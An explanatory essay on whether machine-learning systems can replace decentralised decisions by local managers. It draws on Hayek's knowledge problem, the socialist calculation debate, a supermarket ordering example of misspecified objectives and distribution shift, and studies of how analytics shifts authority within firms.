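# Can learned systems replace decentralised decisions? Local knowledge, wrong objectives and changing conditions

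## What decentralised decisions know, and three ways a model can fall short

Many economic decisions are decentralised, meaning that the person or firm on the spot makes them, using what they know and want. For example, a loan officer judges a borrower, a car owner sets a rental price, and a shop manager orders stock. The alternative is to send the facts to a centre that makes the choice. Economists argued about that alternative for much of the twentieth century, mostly with whole economies in mind. Machine learning has reopened the argument on a smaller scale, because a company can now have software set the orders, prices or credit limits that its local staff used to set.

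In an invented but ordinary case, a woman manages a small supermarket opposite a railway station, one of four hundred shops in a chain. Every afternoon she orders sandwiches, bread, milk and fruit for the next day. She knows that the school behind the shop has its sports day on Friday, that a care home sends someone for twelve loaves on Tuesdays, that the left-hand chiller is failing and won't hold a full load of milk, and that yesterday the sandwiches ran out at noon and people left without buying anything. She can press a melon and tell whether the batch will last until the weekend. Head office has none of this on record, but it does have information she lacks, including the sales of every product in all four hundred shops, the suppliers' terms and next month's advertising.

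She doesn't make ideal decisions either. Customers complain to her about empty shelves, while the cost of waste is absorbed into the regional accounts, so she tends to order too much. Any case for replacing or keeping her has to compare the orders she actually places with those the software would actually place.

### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises set the terms of the older argument, which was about socialism, in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that people in a socialist state would still trade consumer goods and could use money to do so. A beer drinker, for example, could trade away his ration of soft drinks. But the state would own all the capital goods, the machines and materials used to make other things, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices. Mises wrote that people can prefer 1,000 hectolitres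 of wine to 800 without doing any arithmetic, but a planner choosing between a hydroelectric scheme and a bigger coal mine needs prices. Each project uses many intermediate goods over many years, and prices put them all in one unit so that the planner can work out which project is cheaper.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, answered that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. The board announces a price for every good. Managers of state firms, workers and consumers take those prices as fixed and decide what to make, supply and buy. The board then raises the price of any good in shortage and lowers the price of any good in surplus, and everyone decides again. Lange expected the corrections to be small because the board would start from existing prices. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's 1990 introduction to Mises's essay, managers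 were instructed to produce at the lowest cost and to make marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) equal to the price. Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, asked in a 1940 rejoinder what would motivate managers to follow these instructions and how anyone could check that they had.

Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, records that Lange promised a reply that autumn but answered the criticism only a quarter of a century later. By then he could point to computers. In his reply, *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange recalled the objection that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy in balance, and answered that a computer would solve them in under a second. He saw the market itself as a slow computing device. He granted that some problems would be too large for any computer, and that computed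 forecasts of consumer demand would still need confirming in real shops. But the essay is about solving the equations, and Lange took for granted that somebody could supply the numbers in them.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had already put the difficulty of filling them in at the centre of the dispute. If someone has all the relevant information, a given system of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, the remaining problem is one of logic. He argued that the data for a whole society are never "given" to a single mind, but are scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) restates this view, describing the planner's difficulty as epistemic and not merely computational, because no complete table of data exists at the start and the entries change while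 the system is running.

Hayek argued that whether central planning or planning divided among many individuals is more efficient depends mainly on which makes fuller use of existing knowledge. That in turn, he wrote, depends on whether it is easier to bring the scattered knowledge to the centre or to give each individual the extra knowledge he needs. He had little doubt that divided planning was better, but this is an empirical claim, and a technology that makes collecting and processing facts much easier could change the answer.

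### Local knowledge, tacit knowledge and prices

The answer also depends on the kind of knowledge involved, and Hayek distinguished two. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and he conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best of it. Local knowledge, which he described as knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", is held by the people who are there. His everyday examples are a machine standing half idle, surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, and the shipper who makes a living by filling empty space on tramp steamers. Head office can look up how fast strawberries spoil at eight degrees, which is scientific knowledge, but it takes local knowledge to know that a particular shop's chiller has warmed to eight degrees.

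He also thought that local knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics. To compile statistics, an office has to group together things that differ in location, quality or other ways, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. For example, the stock entry "Milk, two litres, forty units" can include both cartons that expire tomorrow and cartons that expire in a week.

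Some knowledge is also hard to report because the person who uses it cannot fully put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of this tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with the cyclist, who can keep his balance without being able to say how, even if his theory of it is quite mistaken. Recognising a face works the same way. The British police of the time built likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, but the composite was still only one clue among others. Polanyi argues that we rely on the particulars while attending to the whole that they make up. If we attend to the particulars themselves, we perform worse, as when a batsman looks at his bat instead of the ball. He later summarised the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell".

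Writers often conflate local and tacit knowledge, but the difference matters for software. Knowing about the sports day is local knowledge, and the manager could report it in one line on a form with a box for "events this week". Judging a melon by touch is a tacit skill that any good greengrocer in any town has, and no form would capture it. A pressure sensor and several thousand examples of good and bad melons might, since software can learn from examples that nobody has explained. On Polanyi's account, medical students learn diagnosis in a somewhat similar way. The textbook lists the symptoms, and the students learn to apply the list by practising at the bedside.

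The person on the spot also needs to know about conditions elsewhere. Hayek's solution was the price system, and he used tin as an example. Suppose tin becomes scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has failed. Its price rises, and users economise or switch to substitutes without knowing which of the two happened. The substitutes then become more expensive too, and the adjustment spreads through people who never learn the original cause. The price is enough because the right response, to use less tin, is the same in either case. Similarly, if a frost raises the wholesale price of strawberries by a third, the shop manager can order fewer and put out more plums without knowing about the frost.

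Hayek did not claim that such adjustments are perfect, and he noted that prices serve this purpose less well as they become more rigid. His argument also applies only partly to the shop, because he was writing about whole economies and a supermarket chain already plans centrally. Wholesale prices come from outside the chain, but head office has no market price to help it decide which shop should get the last pallet of bottled water.

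### How a learned system would place the order

A learned system, or model, is software that gets its behaviour from being fitted to data, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. To build one for ordering, the chain's engineers assemble a very long table. Each row describes one product in one shop on one day: the price, the day of the week, the temperature, whether the product was on promotion, how many sold a week earlier and, in the last column, how many sold that day. The model is a formula with many adjustable settings. During training, a program runs the formula on past rows, compares its predictions with the last column and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error, repeating this millions of times. The engineers then give the model tomorrow's row without the last column, and it predicts how many will sell.

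The objective is the quantity that a system is trained or told to raise, or to lower if it is an error. In the shop there are two objectives, one for forecasting sales and one for deciding how many sandwiches to order based on the forecast. For the order, the chain might tell the system to raise recorded daily profit. That figure is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the chain really wants, which is presumably a shop that does well for years. Lange's computerised planning also needed an objective, which the planners had to choose before any calculation could begin. He suggested the growth of national income over a certain period.

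What the model does depends on its objective, the design of its formula and the table. People choose the table's columns, and a fact that leaves no trace in any of them has no effect on the order. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* illustrates this with a loan interview, where a bank might keep the transcript and the repayment record but no record of the handshake.

### Three failures in one shop

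Suppose that the chain hands the ordering to such a system. One way for it to go wrong is through a misspecified objective, an objective that differs from what the system's users, or the people affected, really want. Say a sandwich costs the shop £2 and sells for £3. One more sandwich on the order earns £1 if somebody buys it and loses £2 if nobody does. If *p* is the probability that it sells, ordering it raises expected daily profit when

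*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 2,

which means when *p* is above 2/3. The system therefore stops at the sandwich with a two-in-three chance of selling, and on about two days in three the shelf empties. Now suppose that some commuters who find it empty switch to the rival shop for good, at an average cost of £3 in future profit for every sandwich the shop fails to supply. An extra sandwich that sells now earns £1 and saves £3. The condition becomes *p* × 4 > (1 − *p*) × 2, and the threshold falls to 1/3. The sales forecast is the same in both calculations, and it may be flawless. More data would only help the system hit the wrong quantity more exactly. The remedy is to change the objective, and for that somebody has to notice the lost commuters and put a figure on them.

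Mises had seen a version of this in money accounts. He observed that someone working out whether a waterworks will pay can enter the loss of tourist traffic, but not the beauty of the waterfall that the scheme would spoil. Mises thought this was no great trouble, because people can weigh beauty directly alongside the accounts. But a system whose objective has no term for the waterfall's beauty gives it no weight. A central office cannot always look up the right weights either, because, according to Hayek, only the people concerned know the relative importance of their ends.

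The sports day produces a different failure. Two hundred parents will want cold drinks on Friday afternoon, and the order will fall short even if the objective is right, because the model's data doesn't include the school calendar. This failure is missing local information, meaning facts that bear on the right decision and are known on the spot but do not reach the model. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) models such facts as the human's "private context", and gives the example of a detailed health record that is not yet in electronic form. The machine has a private context as well, such as genome data that no doctor could survey in full. The shop's sandwich records have a subtler gap. On the day the sandwiches sold out by noon, the till recorded thirty sales. Training treats thirty as the number people wanted, although the manager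 saw other customers leave without one.

When a model lacks information, one can either supply it or let the person who has it decide. Supplying it may take little effort. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) cites Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), who showed that it can be better to ask people for the particular information an algorithm lacks than for a complete forecast. The chain would ask its manager whether anything unusual is happening on Friday and let the software choose the number of bottles.

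A model can also fall short because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was trained on and those in which it is used. Suppose an insurance company opposite the station tells all nine hundred of its staff to work from home. The model's input for the next day, a Tuesday at fourteen degrees with no promotion, looks the same as before, but demand on such a day has fallen from ninety sandwiches to forty. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because of change, and that firms keep going by adjusting daily to circumstances nobody knew the day before. A model fitted to earlier years doesn't adjust this way unless its engineers provide for it. They can watch for a run of errors, retrain the model on the days since the move, and hand the ordering back to the manager in the meantime. Adding more data from before the move won't help and may slow the correction.

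Each failure affects forecasts differently. Missing information causes scattered errors on days when something local happened. A shift in conditions causes errors that begin on a particular date and continue. A misspecified objective may not cause any forecasting errors, so a chain that checks only forecast accuracy could miss it. One event can cause two failures at once. If the manager heard about the insurer's plans in the sandwich queue a month ahead, the chain was missing local information about a coming shift, and asking her would have helped sooner than retraining the model.

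She can fail in the same three ways. She dreads complaints, so her objective differs from the chain's. She doesn't know what is selling forty miles away, and she may go on ordering for the commuters for weeks after they have gone.

### Who decides, and what the dispute turns on

The chain can divide ordering decisions between the manager and the software in several ways. Delegation means giving the right to decide to another party, whether a person or a model. The chain could delegate ordering to the software but let the manager override it, which means replacing the model's decision with her own. Or it could use partial control, in which the model sets a default and she may change it within limits, say by up to a fifth in either direction.

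*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models a principal who has an algorithm's prediction and must either act on it or delegate to an agent with private information and possibly different aims. In this model, delegation is best exactly when the principal would make the same yes-or-no decision as the agent if she had the agent's information. The agent's extra knowledge is therefore not enough to justify delegation. For example, a manager who knows about the sports day but would over-order anyway might still lose the decision.

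Those who would replace local decisions and those who would protect them divide on four questions.

1. Can models learn the knowledge that is now dispersed? Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is turning much of it into something a centre can own, while the Cosmos Institute replies that some of it does not exist until people act.
2. What happens when a system raises a proxy for what people want? The sandwich example has an easy repair once someone spots the lost customers. It is less clear who could write down an objective for a lender or a landlord, or whose wishes it should express.
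3. Do human overrides add knowledge or error? When the manager doubles Friday's order of drinks, she may be acting on the sports day or on her fear of an empty shelf, and the order form shows the same number either way.
4. What happens when conditions change? The manager may notice the missing commuters on the first morning, or she may trust to habit for longer than it takes engineers to retrain a model.

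## The case that models can take over local knowledge

Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot depends on that person's knowledge being hard to transfer. If a company could cheaply copy the knowledge into a database or a trained model, it could make every decision centrally and see how one shop's order affects other shops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is making this possible inside firms. Earlier writers made a bolder argument about whole economies.

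### Planning by computer

According to the Cosmos Institute, Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962 so that planners could allocate resources without private property or market prices. The CIA took the idea seriously enough to set up a task force. Lange expressed the same confidence in fast calculation in his 1967 essay.

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell worked out a detailed later version in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). Their planners keep a table of how much of each input every product uses, and use it to compute the total labour time each product takes, including the labour in its materials. The table covers millions of products, but most of its entries are zero because most products use few of the possible inputs, so a computer can reach a good answer by repeated approximation. Consumers pay with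 tokens they earn by working, and shops set whatever prices clear the shelves. If a product sells for more than its labour time, the planners make more of it, and if it sells for less, they make less. The scheme keeps consumer prices, as Lange's did, but replaces the market in machines and materials with calculation. Mises had thought no economy could do without that market.

Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang's claim that AI now offers "a real alternative" to market signals. They also quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who asks whether Hayek would accept central planning if the planners' computing power improved tremendously. On Hayek's own account he would not, because a faster computer doesn't help a planner who lacks the data. Cockshott and Cottrell expect factories and shops to send that data over a network, which works for whatever they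 already record. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add a claim about the knowledge that nobody has recorded.

### How local knowledge becomes something a company can own

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use "transformative AI" to mean AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. They expect it to make local knowledge alienable, a legal term for property that its owner can transfer to somebody else. Some of that knowledge is already explicit and only needs digitising, for example with software that reads old paper records. Some is tacit, and a model can learn it from data on skilled people at work, such as transcripts or recordings of their eye movements. AI also finds patterns that no local person knew, for instance in fraud detection. A shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that Walmart's analysts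 can now know more than the shopkeeper, because they have detailed data from every till.

A company that trains a model on an expert's work keeps the model when the expert leaves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the expert's position the "codifier's curse". When an expert solves an unusual problem and logs the solution, her private experience becomes the firm's capital, and the task moves closer to automation. The result resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person acts in their own interest and all of them end up worse off. The supermarket manager faces a small version of this each time she fills in the box for "events this week". If she believes she will eventually lose her job because of her answers, she may fill it in badly, and then head office won't get knowledge that it could have had.

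Even if the knowledge can be transferred, headquarters may not be its best owner. In slides for a September 2025 workshop, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig showed a simpler model with one entrepreneur and one headquarters. Once the knowledge was transferable, either party could own both it and the equipment. The better owner depended on how much each party's effort was worth, alone and combined with the other's. In the chapter, they add a second manager and a gain from coordinating the two local businesses.

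### Two managers and a headquarters

One example is a café franchise with a headquarters and two café managers. Each café belongs either to its manager or to headquarters. The three parties first agree who will own what. Each then puts in effort that is useful mainly within this business. For example, a manager might master the neighbourhood's favourite dishes and find suppliers for them. Finally, the parties produce and bargain over the surplus, which is the value they have created together.

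The contracts between them are incomplete because they cannot cover every contingency or oblige anyone to put in a particular amount of effort. A manager deciding how much to learn about her neighbourhood therefore looks ahead to the bargain. She will make all the effort to learn but receive only part of what it adds, so she learns less than would be best for the three of them together. Headquarters also does too little, for the same reason, so an ownership arrangement that rewards effort more strongly produces a larger surplus. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed this theory of ownership in papers published in 1986 and 1990.

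Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the parties divide the surplus by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the three could join a group. Each party adds the amount by which its joining raises what the group's members can produce with the assets they own. The model also assumes that the two managers cannot produce anything jointly without headquarters.

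In three of the six orders a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she can make alone. In one order she arrives to find headquarters there by itself. In the other two she comes last and completes the group. When her effort creates extra value, she therefore receives

- half of what the effort would be worth if she worked alone,
- a sixth of what it would be worth if she worked with headquarters only, and
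- a third of what it is worth when all three work together.

Ownership matters because it determines what people could do without one another. A manager who owns her café can open it even if talks with headquarters fail, which raises her share. If headquarters owns the café, she has nothing to work with on her own.

Two numbers describe the business. Local autonomy, α, compares the value of a manager's effort when she runs her café alone with its value when she runs it with headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which the value of effort rises when headquarters directs both cafés together. It is at least 1.

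### Three results

Suppose that another hour of a manager's effort is worth £12 when she works with headquarters and her own café, and that α is 0.2, so that the hour is worth £2.40 if she works alone. If she owns the café, the bargain gives her a sixth of £12 and half of £2.40, or £3.20. If headquarters owns both cafés, she gets nothing for working alone. But headquarters now brings both cafés to the bargain, so she gets a sixth of £12 × λ, which is £2 × λ. That is more than £3.20 when λ is above 1.6. She also receives a third of what her hour is worth with all three working together, but that amount is the same whoever owns the cafés. The general condition is the first proposition of the chapter. Central ownership yields the larger surplus if

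λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to work hard when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't. So above the threshold, everybody works harder under central ownership.

That calculation leaves out local knowledge. For the second proposition, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that each café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the place, and that she cannot transfer this knowledge. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, it cannot use one manager's café when it deals with the other, so the multiplier has no effect. With the same figures, a manager gets £2 for her hour if headquarters owns the cafés and £3.20 if she owns hers. Headquarters' own incentives are the same either way. Local ownership is therefore better, however large λ would otherwise be. Hayek reached the same conclusion, but without considering effort or bargaining.

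If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own each café and the knowledge needed to run it. The condition λ > 1 + 3α then applies again.

The third proposition concerns a headquarters that could have all the knowledge and still be unable to think about all of it. Let there be *N* cafés, and let headquarters be able to process only *K* of them in time to act. Central ownership yields the larger surplus if

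λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

The first factor appears because only *K* of the *N* managers benefit from coordination when headquarters owns everything, whereas all *N* have a fallback when they own their cafés. With two cafés and a headquarters that can process both, the condition reduces to λ > 1 + 3α. The table gives the threshold for ten cafés.

| Cafés that headquarters can process (*K*) | Threshold for λ if α = 0.2 | Threshold for λ if α = 0.6 |
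|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 8.67 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 3.47 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.73 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K*, because models can take in hundreds of pages at once, look up facts in very large data stores and work faster than before. For the chain of four hundred supermarkets, with α at 0.2, the threshold falls from about 4.8 if head office can process information from a hundred shops to about 1.2 if it can process information from all of them.

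Central ownership is better if λ is above the threshold, but it may also be better if λ is below it. When headquarters owns the cafés, the managers may work less hard while headquarters works harder, and the firm gains overall if headquarters' effort is worth enough.

### What the model takes as given

AI enters this bargain only as a change in two assumptions, that knowledge can move and that headquarters can process more of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for any business. They also treat λ as the same whether headquarters coordinates two units or two hundred, which they acknowledge is a strong simplification. Another simplification works in the opposite direction, by understating what headquarters could do with cafés whose knowledge it cannot process. In the part of the bargain where one manager deals with headquarters alone, her effort at such a café earns nothing, though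 a real head office would presumably apply some rule of thumb there.

A larger limitation is that ownership in this model affects only effort. After bargaining, the three parties use everything they have together, whoever owns it, so the same efforts always produce the same surplus. No one in the model makes a mistake such as ordering too few sandwiches, and Hayek's worry about missing knowledge appears only indirectly, as weaker incentives for the people who have it. Avi Goldfarb, an economist who wrote a published comment on the chapter, says he has "quibbles" with the leap from the model to conclusions about Hayek and command economies.

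Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also take the surplus as given. They assume that it rises with each party's effort, with diminishing returns, and that one party's effort never makes another's less valuable. The three parties disagree about how to divide the surplus but not about what counts towards it. In the supermarket example, software that raised recorded daily profit drove commuters to a rival. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model cannot represent that mistake, because in it the quantity that headquarters raises is always the one it should want to raise. Its results hold for a firm that already has the right objective, but they are no evidence that a firm with a central system will have one.

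### Knowledge that moves outward

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts that AI can make tacit knowledge transferable but questions which way that knowledge will move. He points out that in many franchises the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, which has the skills in marketing and supply chains, while the franchisee follows a manual. If AI can codify what headquarters knows, the franchisee may no longer need headquarters. A restaurant owner could do the demand forecasting, stock planning and customer analysis that used to take a large company's resources.

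In the model, this raises α, since a manager with good software can do more alone. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for two cafés goes from 1.6 to 2.8, and for ten cafés the right-hand column of the table applies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had allowed that headquarters' knowledge may flow to the periphery, but they expect central ownership to remain better where the local businesses depend heavily on one another. Whether they or Goldfarb is right about a particular industry depends on how much AI raises α there and how large λ is, and neither side has measured these.

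Goldfarb also doubts that coordination requires a common owner. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, give small sellers logistics, payments and analytics, but the sellers still decide what to sell. In the bargaining model, the multiplier applies only when headquarters owns the assets. If a platform can give independent owners most of that gain, much of the case for central ownership disappears, although the sellers depend on the platform's terms.

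He also expects access to AI to spread widely, and cites a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024. More recent figures from American firms partly support him. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that workers used AI for their own tasks in 23 per cent of firms, or 41 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Some of these workers were at firms that had not adopted AI. But workers used it mainly for writing, analysing documents and looking things up. AI gives them a better tool for these tasks, but no more authority over prices or stock.

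A newer model separates two abilities that both sides tend to run together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish competence, meaning skill at particular tasks, from coordination, meaning the ability to work well with others. In their illustrative example, greater competence raises output per worker without changing the best size of a firm. The best size depends on coordination, *c*, and equals

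1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1.

Human specialists with a *c* of 0.75 do best in firms of six. At 0.9 the best size is between sixteen and seventeen, and at 1 or above a bigger firm always produces more per worker. In the fuller model, AI that is competent but coordinates badly can make firms smaller, because one manager can do more with AI agents. If its coordination passes the threshold, large AI-heavy firms can suddenly take over the market. Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts, and they judge that current AI is still fairly poor at coordinating.

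They support that judgement with a 2025 study by Mert Cemri and colleagues, who found that teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of the tasks in their tests. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the same study in favour of centralising, because it suggests that one strong system does better than several weaker ones. The two uses are compatible, because bad teamwork among AI agents favours centralising if a single system can take in a whole firm's data, but limits how large the firm can grow if the work needs thousands of agents.

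Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several further reasons why some decisions may stay local. People still have an advantage in dexterity, in reading faces and in rare cases for which there is little data. Signals also take time to travel. A radio message can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to decide for itself. Laws may require a human decision, or people may prefer one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that the point about human skill conflicts with their premise that AI can do all cognitive work. That is a fair defence of their argument, but it makes their conclusion much weaker for present systems than for future ones. Some AI developers reject that conclusion for future systems too. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek in arguing that gathering knowledge for a centralised intelligence "faces the same challenge" as central planning, according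 to a *Wall Street Journal* report that DBx (2026) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek.

### What the history of retail chains can show

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that control is already moving to the centre, and their first evidence comes from shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its outlets from headquarters with an expert system, software that applies rules taken from human experts. The system used forecasts of customer traffic to determine when each shop should mix dough and bake, which varieties it should promote, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder Debbi Fields said that a shop manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

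Walmart did something similar on a far larger scale. From 1987 a private satellite network connected its shops to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, so staff there could see the sales of each product as they happened. By 1991 a system called Retail Link was automatically generating each shop's replenishment orders. Central managers, each responsible for a category of goods, decided what every shop would stock and how much of it.

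The manager opposite the railway station makes these decisions every afternoon, and Walmart's growth shows that a chain can prosper while making them centrally. But it doesn't show that the head office in Bentonville had the shops' local knowledge. Walmart may have failed to anticipate many sports days and still gained more from coordinating its deliveries and bargaining with suppliers than it lost on cold drinks. Both companies also started with older kinds of software, so their early experience is better evidence about networks and central records than about learned systems.

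The four largest American retailers made less than 15 per cent of the sector's sales in the 1970s and make more than 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than a hundred employees received over half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the market share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown much more in sales than in staff.

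This is consistent with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's theory, as they say, but concentration has many other causes. Chains also grow through mergers, cheap finance and lower prices from suppliers, and the chapter reports that add-on purchases by private equity firms rose from 43 per cent of buyouts in 2002 to almost 72 per cent in 2020. Growth could also lead firms to adopt technology, rather than the reverse, since a large firm can spread the cost of software over more sales. Testing whether authority has moved requires evidence from inside firms, because market share is a poor measure of who decides. A chain that doubles in size may still let each manager order her own sandwiches.

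### Who decides inside firms

In *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority*, Labro, Lang and Omartian (2023) used confidential census data on more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants to compare the use of predictive analytics with the authority of plant managers. Predictive analytics is software that forecasts such things as demand and defects from past data. Where plants used more predictive analytics, headquarters delegated fewer decisions and had more control over what data the plant collected, and the plant spent less on managers' pay. Targets were also more accurate, and bonuses, promotions and dismissals depended more closely on measured performance.

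The Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor* reports that the study covered decisions on hiring, promotion and pay, advertising, pricing and the introduction of new products, and capital spending. Eva Labro's explanation there is close to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's. She says the data substitute for the plant manager's private knowledge, so headquarters has less need to delegate. With better forecasts of demand, for example, it can adjust prices and the range of products without relying on local expertise. However, none of the decisions studied concerns how to run a particular machine on a particular morning, where one would expect local knowledge to matter most.

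The result is an association, and firms that planned to centralise anyway may have bought the software to help them do it. In an earlier version, *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture* (2019), Labro and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with a test based on increased government demand for data, which gives a plant a reason to collect data unrelated to its own plans for reorganising. The results held up. Plants that increased their use of analytics between 2010 and 2015 also carried less inventory and shipped more. They narrowed their range of products too, which may have removed waste or goods that only some local customers wanted. Use of analytics was greatest in stable industries, where a forecast from past data is most likely to remain valid.

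Such software doesn't always raise output either. *The Power of Prediction* (2021), based on a survey of over 30,000 American manufacturing establishments, reports that plants using predictive analytics had up to $918,000 more in sales than competitors with similar inputs, but only where other features of the workplace complemented the software.

Swiss firms show the opposite pattern to the American plants. Lehmann (2026), in *HR analytics*, studied software that analyses data about employees, for instance to explain resignations or plan shifts. In theory, such software could move decisions either up or down. It can show headquarters what only local staff used to know, but it can also give local staff new information and make it easier to check that they are acting in the firm's interest. In a survey of nearly 500 firms, those that used the software left more decisions to people lower down,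 after adjusting for size, industry, strategy and other differences. According to Lehmann's German summary, *HR-Analytics* (2026), strategic decisions had moved from top to middle management, and staff without managerial roles made more of the operational decisions. The main changes were in work scheduling, the definition of tasks and investment. Lehmann attributes the contrast with Labro and colleagues to the type of technology, since the Swiss study covers everything from simple dashboards to systems that manage people automatically.

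An earlier study, *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014), helps to explain why the type of technology should matter. Bloom and colleagues assume that people handle the problems they can and pass the rest up. Technology that helps people find information lets them handle more themselves, while easier communication lets them refer more problems to their managers. Data from American and European manufacturers showed both effects. Plant managers had more autonomy where they had enterprise resource planning, software that puts a company's orders, stock and accounts in one system. Production workers had more where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy where there were data networks. The findings also held when Bloom and colleagues used differences in telephone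 and data costs caused by national regulation, which individual firms did not choose.

A learned system can help local managers make decisions or help head office make those decisions instead. If the supermarket chain shows the sales forecast to the manager, she can order better than before, and if it sends her shop's data to head office, she may no longer need to order at all. The same forecast can serve either purpose. Labro and colleagues found that American headquarters mostly took over the decisions, at least for hiring and marketing, but that was a choice about how to use the software.

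Firms' choices seem to depend on the two considerations in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. In *Delegation in Multi‐Establishment Firms*, McElheran looked at who had the right to buy information technology in companies with several sites. Companies tended to delegate the purchase where a site had better information than headquarters or gained a lot from adapting to its own circumstances, and to centralise it where coordination within the firm mattered more. Most let some sites decide for themselves while headquarters decided for others.

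## The case that the knowledge cannot be collected

Head offices have taken over some decisions from local staff, but critics of central planning think there is a limit to this, because some local knowledge can never reach the centre. They give four reasons, often without distinguishing them. People cannot put some of their knowledge into words. Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. People may gain by misreporting what they know. And some events may be unpredictable however much anyone knows. The distinctions matter because better AI affects each reason differently. For example, a far more capable model could probably learn most unspoken skills, but it would not give a shop manager any more reason to be honest with head office.

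Most of these critics are writing about whole economies. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI may improve planning within firms and governments, and thinks such planning works best inside a competitive market with real prices. But all four reasons concern what a central decision-maker can find out, so they apply to a supermarket chain as well as to a ministry.

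### Skills that nobody can put into words

The Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who meets a local business owner asking to extend his loan. During the meeting she senses that something isn't right. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he has changed since they last met, but she experiences these as a single impression. If head office asked her to list the signs, she could name only a few.

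The bank could do without a list, however, by filming several thousand such meetings, waiting to see which loans went bad and training a model to predict the outcome from the film. Something like this has already happened with driving. Polanyi wrote that schooling in the theory of the motor car could not replace a driver's skill, and people long treated driving as a standard case of knowledge that nobody could transfer. Self-driving cars now perform very well. Polanyi may still be right about theory, since the cars' software learned largely from examples of driving and not from a textbook, but the bank could train its model on examples too.

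The Cosmos Institute replies that driving mostly involves seeing things and moving in response, in a physical setting that allows few actions. The bank manager has to interpret what another person means and intends. She has a stake in the result, since a bad loan would hurt her reputation, and she knows what is normal for a business in that town. She also takes part in the conversation, so what she learns depends partly on what she asks.

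The bank manager's stake may sharpen her attention, but it may also lead her to refuse sound loans that would embarrass her if they failed. Her part in the conversation is a more serious difficulty for a model trained on film, because the film contains only the answers to her questions. The bank would also never find out whether the people she turned away would have repaid. The Cosmos Institute allows that a model could learn which questions to ask if it held the interviews itself. It then argues that someone must still decide what to record, and that this choice already relies on human judgement. That is true of any dataset, but an engineer at head office could make the choice, so the argument doesn't show that the bank manager should keep the lending decision.

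Boettke, Candela and Truitt, in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024), connect tacit knowledge with another skill, noticing problems worth solving. They take from Polanyi an old puzzle about searching for a solution. If you know what you are looking for, you have no problem, and if you don't know, you can't expect to find it. Polanyi's answer was that people can recognise a solution they could not have described beforehand, much as someone doing a jigsaw recognises the right piece. Entrepreneurs do this in market conditions they know well. Boettke and colleagues argue that if a planner takes over, fewer people are left to recognise problems and solutions. Giving the planner AI doesn't change the comparison, because the firms could have AI too.

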